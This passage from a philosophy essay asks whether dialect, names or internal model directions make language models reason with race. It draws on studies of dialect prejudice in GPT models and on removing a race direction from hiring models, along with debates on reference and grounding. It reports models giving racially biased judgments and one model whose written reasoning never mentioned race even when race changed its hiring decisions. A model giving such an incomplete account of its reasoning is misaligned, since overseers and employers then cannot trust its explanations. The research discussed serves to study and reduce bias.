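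The models answered very differently when the researchers asked about African Americans by name. GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives for African Americans, such as "brilliant", but only negative ones for the dialect, such as "lazy". For three of the older model families, the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in surveys in 1933 and 1951. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have improved only the answers to questions that named African Americans. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which had such training. The averages for the dialect were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

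The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so these numbers are out of date. The example is still useful for comparing theories of proxies, because what would make dialect a proxy for race does not depend on the model's age.

### Is dialect a proxy for race?

On the intention account, the dialect feature is not about race, because the developers did not choose it as a way to select by race. Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to text from the web, including "mock ebonics", in which people imitate the dialect to ridicule its speakers. Those people acted deliberately, but they were not deciding whom to hire or convict. A defender of the account who counted their intentions would be relying on history, as with the bank manager's list of streets.

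Prince and Schwarcz's statistical test checks whether dialect is useful only for what it reveals about race. It isn't useful at all in the invented trials, because no defendant is actually guilty or innocent and so there is no outcome to predict. The test is meant for models that gain accuracy from a proxy, and a merely prejudiced model may gain none. Datta's definition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't refer to the outcome being predicted. Changing the dialect changes the verdict, so dialect has an influence, and whether it counts as a proxy depends on how closely it matches race. The match is weaker in one direction because many Black Americans rarely use the dialect, so an auditor with a strict threshold might not count it as a proxy.

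Johnson's historical account fits dialect at least as well as it fits postal codes. Slavery and segregation help to explain why the dialect developed and who speaks it, and hostile writing about Black people helps to explain why models count it against its speakers. Discrimination isn't the whole explanation, since people also keep a dialect because their family and friends speak it. But the models' prejudice seems tied to this dialect in particular. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text containing errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could account for the results.

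Dialect would probably also be a normative proxy for race in Hellman's sense, since contempt for the way Black people talk expresses much the same thing as contempt for Black people. Hu could go further and say that, for many of its speakers, using the dialect is part of being Black in the social sense, in which case the models would be acting on race itself.

None of these accounts settles whether the models represented the writers as Black. The dialect might activate an internal state that stands for race, which the model then associates with "lazy". Or the model might associate the dialect directly with "lazy" because the two often appeared together in its training text. GPT-4's contradictory answers slightly favour the direct association. If the dialect had activated the same state as the words "African American", it might have produced the same flattering adjectives. But perhaps human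 feedback trained the model to be polite only when a prompt names a group, and left the rest of its associations with race unchanged.

To help distinguish the two routes, researchers could find the model's internal state for race, hold it fixed, and present the tweets again. If its answers were still harsher for the dialect, the dialect must have been affecting them other than through that state.

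### Editing race out of a hiring decision

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) did something similar with hiring. They took 111 real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to interview each one. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

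In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and candidates' chances hardly depended on race or sex. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. For three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points.

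Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, which the researchers suspected was the cause, left the gap about the same. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

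A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses race. To get better evidence, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal states of four models whose developers had released them openly. The procedure for race was as follows:

1. Run the model on a separate set of invented scenarios about Black and white people, and record its internal numbers at each layer.
2. Average the numbers for each group and take the difference, scaled so that numbers with a wide natural spread do not dominate. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
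3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a CV, move its internal state to that midpoint at every layer and every piece of text.

As a formula, the last step is

new state = old state − (position along u − b) × u

Suppose the average position along the direction is 3 for Black candidates and 1 for white candidates, so b is 2. The edit moves a state at 3.4 back by 1.4 and a state at 0.7 forward by 1.3, so both end up at 2. It doesn't change the part of either state at right angles to the direction.

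The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. The models otherwise worked much as before. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without names. They added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or of a university where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The same edit greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had found the direction in scenarios unrelated to these colleges.

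This is better evidence of use than anyone has for race in the X-ray disease detectors, because changing the state changed the decisions. It also suggests that names and colleges affect the decision through a shared internal state. It is less clear that the state is about race, since the names and colleges would fit equally well if it stood for belonging to a group that employers are under pressure to recruit. Researchers could test this by moving the state along the same direction while the model answers a question unrelated to recruitment, such as which inherited diseases a patient's doctor should consider. If the answers changed as they would for a patient of another race, race would be the better interpretation.

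The four colleges also differ in other ways. Morehouse is a men's college, for instance, and some may be more prestigious than others. The study covered only two races and two sexes, and its prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. Other attempts at editing have worked less well. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models by erasing several directions at once, but that the method worked poorly when the prompts were worded differently. A direction that seems to stand for race in one set of prompts may not do so in another.

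The college case may involve both of the ways in which Johnson thinks a program can reason with proxies. Black Americans founded or attended these colleges largely because other colleges would not admit them, so discrimination helps to explain who has such a college on their CV. On her historical account, this makes the college a proxy for race. If the edited state is about race, the model also represents race explicitly. Her definition applies even though the Black candidates benefited, because it does not require a proxy to harm the people it picks out.

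### Ants, a student and a language model

Calling a language model's internal state "a state for race" assumes that the state can be about people at all. Philosophers disagree about this assumption, both for models' internal states and for the words models produce.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example from Putnam. Ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student named Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

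Luke's only source was a one-sentence article that contained the same mistake. He has never met Peano, and his beliefs about "Peano" are true of Gödel. Externalists say the word's history connects it to Peano. Luke got it from a writer, who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because the word has a history and the speaker relies on people who know the difference.

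A language model might have learned the word from the same article. The usual argument that its words don't refer is that a model receives only form (strings of symbols), and form alone doesn't determine what a symbol refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form alone isn't enough, but reply that the strings in a model's training data also have histories, because people wrote "Peano" to refer to Peano. Neither Luke nor the model can inspect that history. The question is then whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen think it seems more like Luke, but don't claim to have a decisive argument.

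Critics can accept all of this about Luke and still think that a model lacks his intention to use a word as other people do. Luke's word may refer to Peano only because he has that intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that externalism does not remove this requirement, because a person can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature. An externalist can therefore still hold that a model's output is meaningless because the model intends nothing.

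Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such requirement has to be undemanding. Young children use words successfully without thinking about reference or communities of speakers. At most, they implicitly intend to use words as others do, and it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. As Mandelkern and Linzen recognize, this reply lowers the standard without showing that models meet it. Externalism answers the objection that a model has never seen an apple, but leaves open whether the model means anything by "apple".

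The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already argued that AI systems' words refer, but they wanted to change the theory first. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, they accuse existing externalist theories of "crippling anthropocentric biases". Saul Kripke's account of names, for example, starts with someone deciding what to call a thing, which seems to require a person with intentions. Cappelen and Dever would keep the idea that content depends on outside connections and drop the details that apply only to human beings. This avoids judging machines by a test designed for people. But anyone who drops requirements so that machines qualify needs an independent reason to keep the requirements that exclude the ants.

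The dispute affects how to describe the dialect study. If a model's words have meaning, GPT-4's output "lazy" could amount to a false statement about a particular writer. If they have none, the output is not a claim about the writer, only a string that people are likely to read as an insult. An employer who acted on the output would turn away the same applicant in either case.

### What would ground a vector?

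A model's internal states are vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could connect such lists to the world. The problem is older than language models. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up symbol after symbol without learning what any of them stands for, and replacing the symbols with numbers doesn't help by itself.

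According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider reference to things in the world the most important. They argue that causal and historical relations can give some models this kind of grounding even if they are trained only on text. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) places them among the philosophers who apply teleological theories to AI, with training playing the role that natural selection plays for the frog. Suppose people reward a model for correct answers about which cities lie on rivers. If training preserves an internal state because it tracks where the rivers are, the state acquires the function of carrying that information. The state can then fail at this function and so misrepresent a city.

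*Meaning and understanding in large language models* objects that if reference is supposed to explain why models succeed, critics can ask whether the models might have succeeded just as well without it. The answer may depend on what the model was trained to do. A model that people reward for true answers can do well only if its answers match the world, so a connection to the world is part of the explanation. A model trained only to predict the next word succeeds by matching text, so its states might be about the word "grapefruit" and the words that usually surround it rather than the fruit itself. But people who write about grapefruit are usually responding to the fruit, and a model might predict their sentences better by tracking facts about it.

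The 2026 paper proposes to ignore training history and look at what people use the system for. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if its training consisted of predicting words. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this purpose, whether or not anyone knows about the component. For example, the Romans made concrete that lasts in seawater without knowing that minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracks. On this view, forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete serve its purpose. Similarly, a state in a chatbot could have the function of tracking cities and rivers even if no engineer had noticed it.

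One argument for this proposal is that it fits what researchers do when they look inside models. They usually care less about a component's origin than about how it helps or harms the work people now use the model for. The proposal also allows for error, since a component that should carry some information can fail to carry it.

The race direction in the hiring models is a difficult case for a theory that bases a state's content on its deployment function. A theory based on training history could treat the state as being about race, because American writing often makes a person's race relevant to what comes next, so tracking race would have helped a model predict the text. But an employer who uses the model to choose good candidates and tells it to ignore race has given it a purpose that tracking race does not serve. In that use, the state seems to have no deployment function of carrying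 information about race, even though editing it removes a racial gap. A defender can answer that people also use the same model for questions about history and medicine, and that the state gets its content from those uses. This answer would not work for a model that a lender built only to predict repayment and that had learned to represent race against the lender's wishes.

### Original and derived intentionality

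If a model's states get their content from what its users want, the content seems to belong more to the users than to the model. The philosopher John Searle thought this was true of everything a computer produces. He distinguished between two kinds of intentionality. A woman's belief that it is raining has original intentionality, which Searle often called intrinsic, because it is about the weather whether or not anyone interprets it. The sentence "it is raining" in her diary is about the weather only because people use those words with that meaning, so its intentionality is derived.

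Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match their shapes with other shapes, which he passes back. The people outside receive sensible answers, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rules, does not understand the symbols either, and that the answers have meaning because people outside the room give it to them.

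One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors, so that he was the entire system, and he would still understand nothing. People who accept the reply think this begs the question, because the man's head might then contain a second set of abilities that he isn't aware of.

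Daniel Dennett attacked the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He thought that human intentionality was also derived, since natural selection gave brains their functions much as engineers give machines theirs. A teleological theorist can similarly argue that content can arise without an interpreter, since no mind gave the fibres in a frog's eye their content. Searle could deny that the fibres have any real intentionality, because he held that a state must be potentially conscious to have it. That makes his position consistent, but his argument about computers then depends on a disputed view about consciousness as well as on the Chinese room thought experiment.

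Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models in 2020. In their example, two people on separate desert islands communicate by an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually cuts one person off and answers in their place. It manages small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to say, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

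Mandelkern and Linzen note that this claim differs from the one they dispute. Bender and Koller are concerned with whether a system can *learn* how words relate to the world, and with meaning in a broader sense than reference. Both sides could therefore be right. The octopus's word "bear" might refer to bears because of where it got the word, even though the octopus would not recognize a bear. Bender and Koller's argument applies to fewer systems than it once did, since many models now train on images as well as text.

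Johnson's proxies do not fit easily on either side of Searle's distinction. A postal code's content is not original, because a column in a spreadsheet has no mind. It isn't derived in the ordinary way either, because the people who use postal codes usually mean nothing about race by them. If their purposes did determine the content, Johnson's theory would become an intention account. On her theory, the content comes from the way people treated one another, whatever they meant by the code.

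### What proxy content implies about AI minds

A lender could write a program whose only rule is to refuse anyone who lives in the South. If Johnson is right about the invented city's history, postal code is about race in that program too, yet the program plainly has no thoughts. Proxy content is therefore not evidence that a much larger model has thoughts. Nor is it evidence that the model is conscious or has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake.

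An explicit representation of race is harder to achieve than proxy content, because something inside the system has to stand for race. But the frog's fibres may represent small dark things without anyone supposing that a fibre understands what it represents. Philosophers who attribute content to language models are often careful not to claim more than that. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the models understand language or have any mental properties. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them, and they argue only about the first. Showing that a model has thoughts would take further evidence, perhaps that its states combine in reasoning and guide what it does across many kinds of task. Showing that it is conscious or has moral status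 would take still more arguments.

The theory is not evidence against machine minds either. Many bankers have used postal codes as proxies, and they are conscious, so a system that does the same could be conscious too.

Someone who agrees with Searle can accept most of Johnson's claims about proxies. They would probably object to her saying that an algorithm can "reason" with proxies, if reasoning requires understanding. But the decision-maker in her definition can be the lender, who uses the program as a tool. The theory would then explain how a lender can decide by race without knowing it, even if the program understands nothing.

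Suppose an employer edits the race direction out of a hiring model, retests it, and finds that it still gives lower scores to applicants who write in African American English. Even if the edit removed the model's only explicit representation of race, on Johnson's theory the dialect could still be about race, and the employer would still be using it to decide whom to interview.
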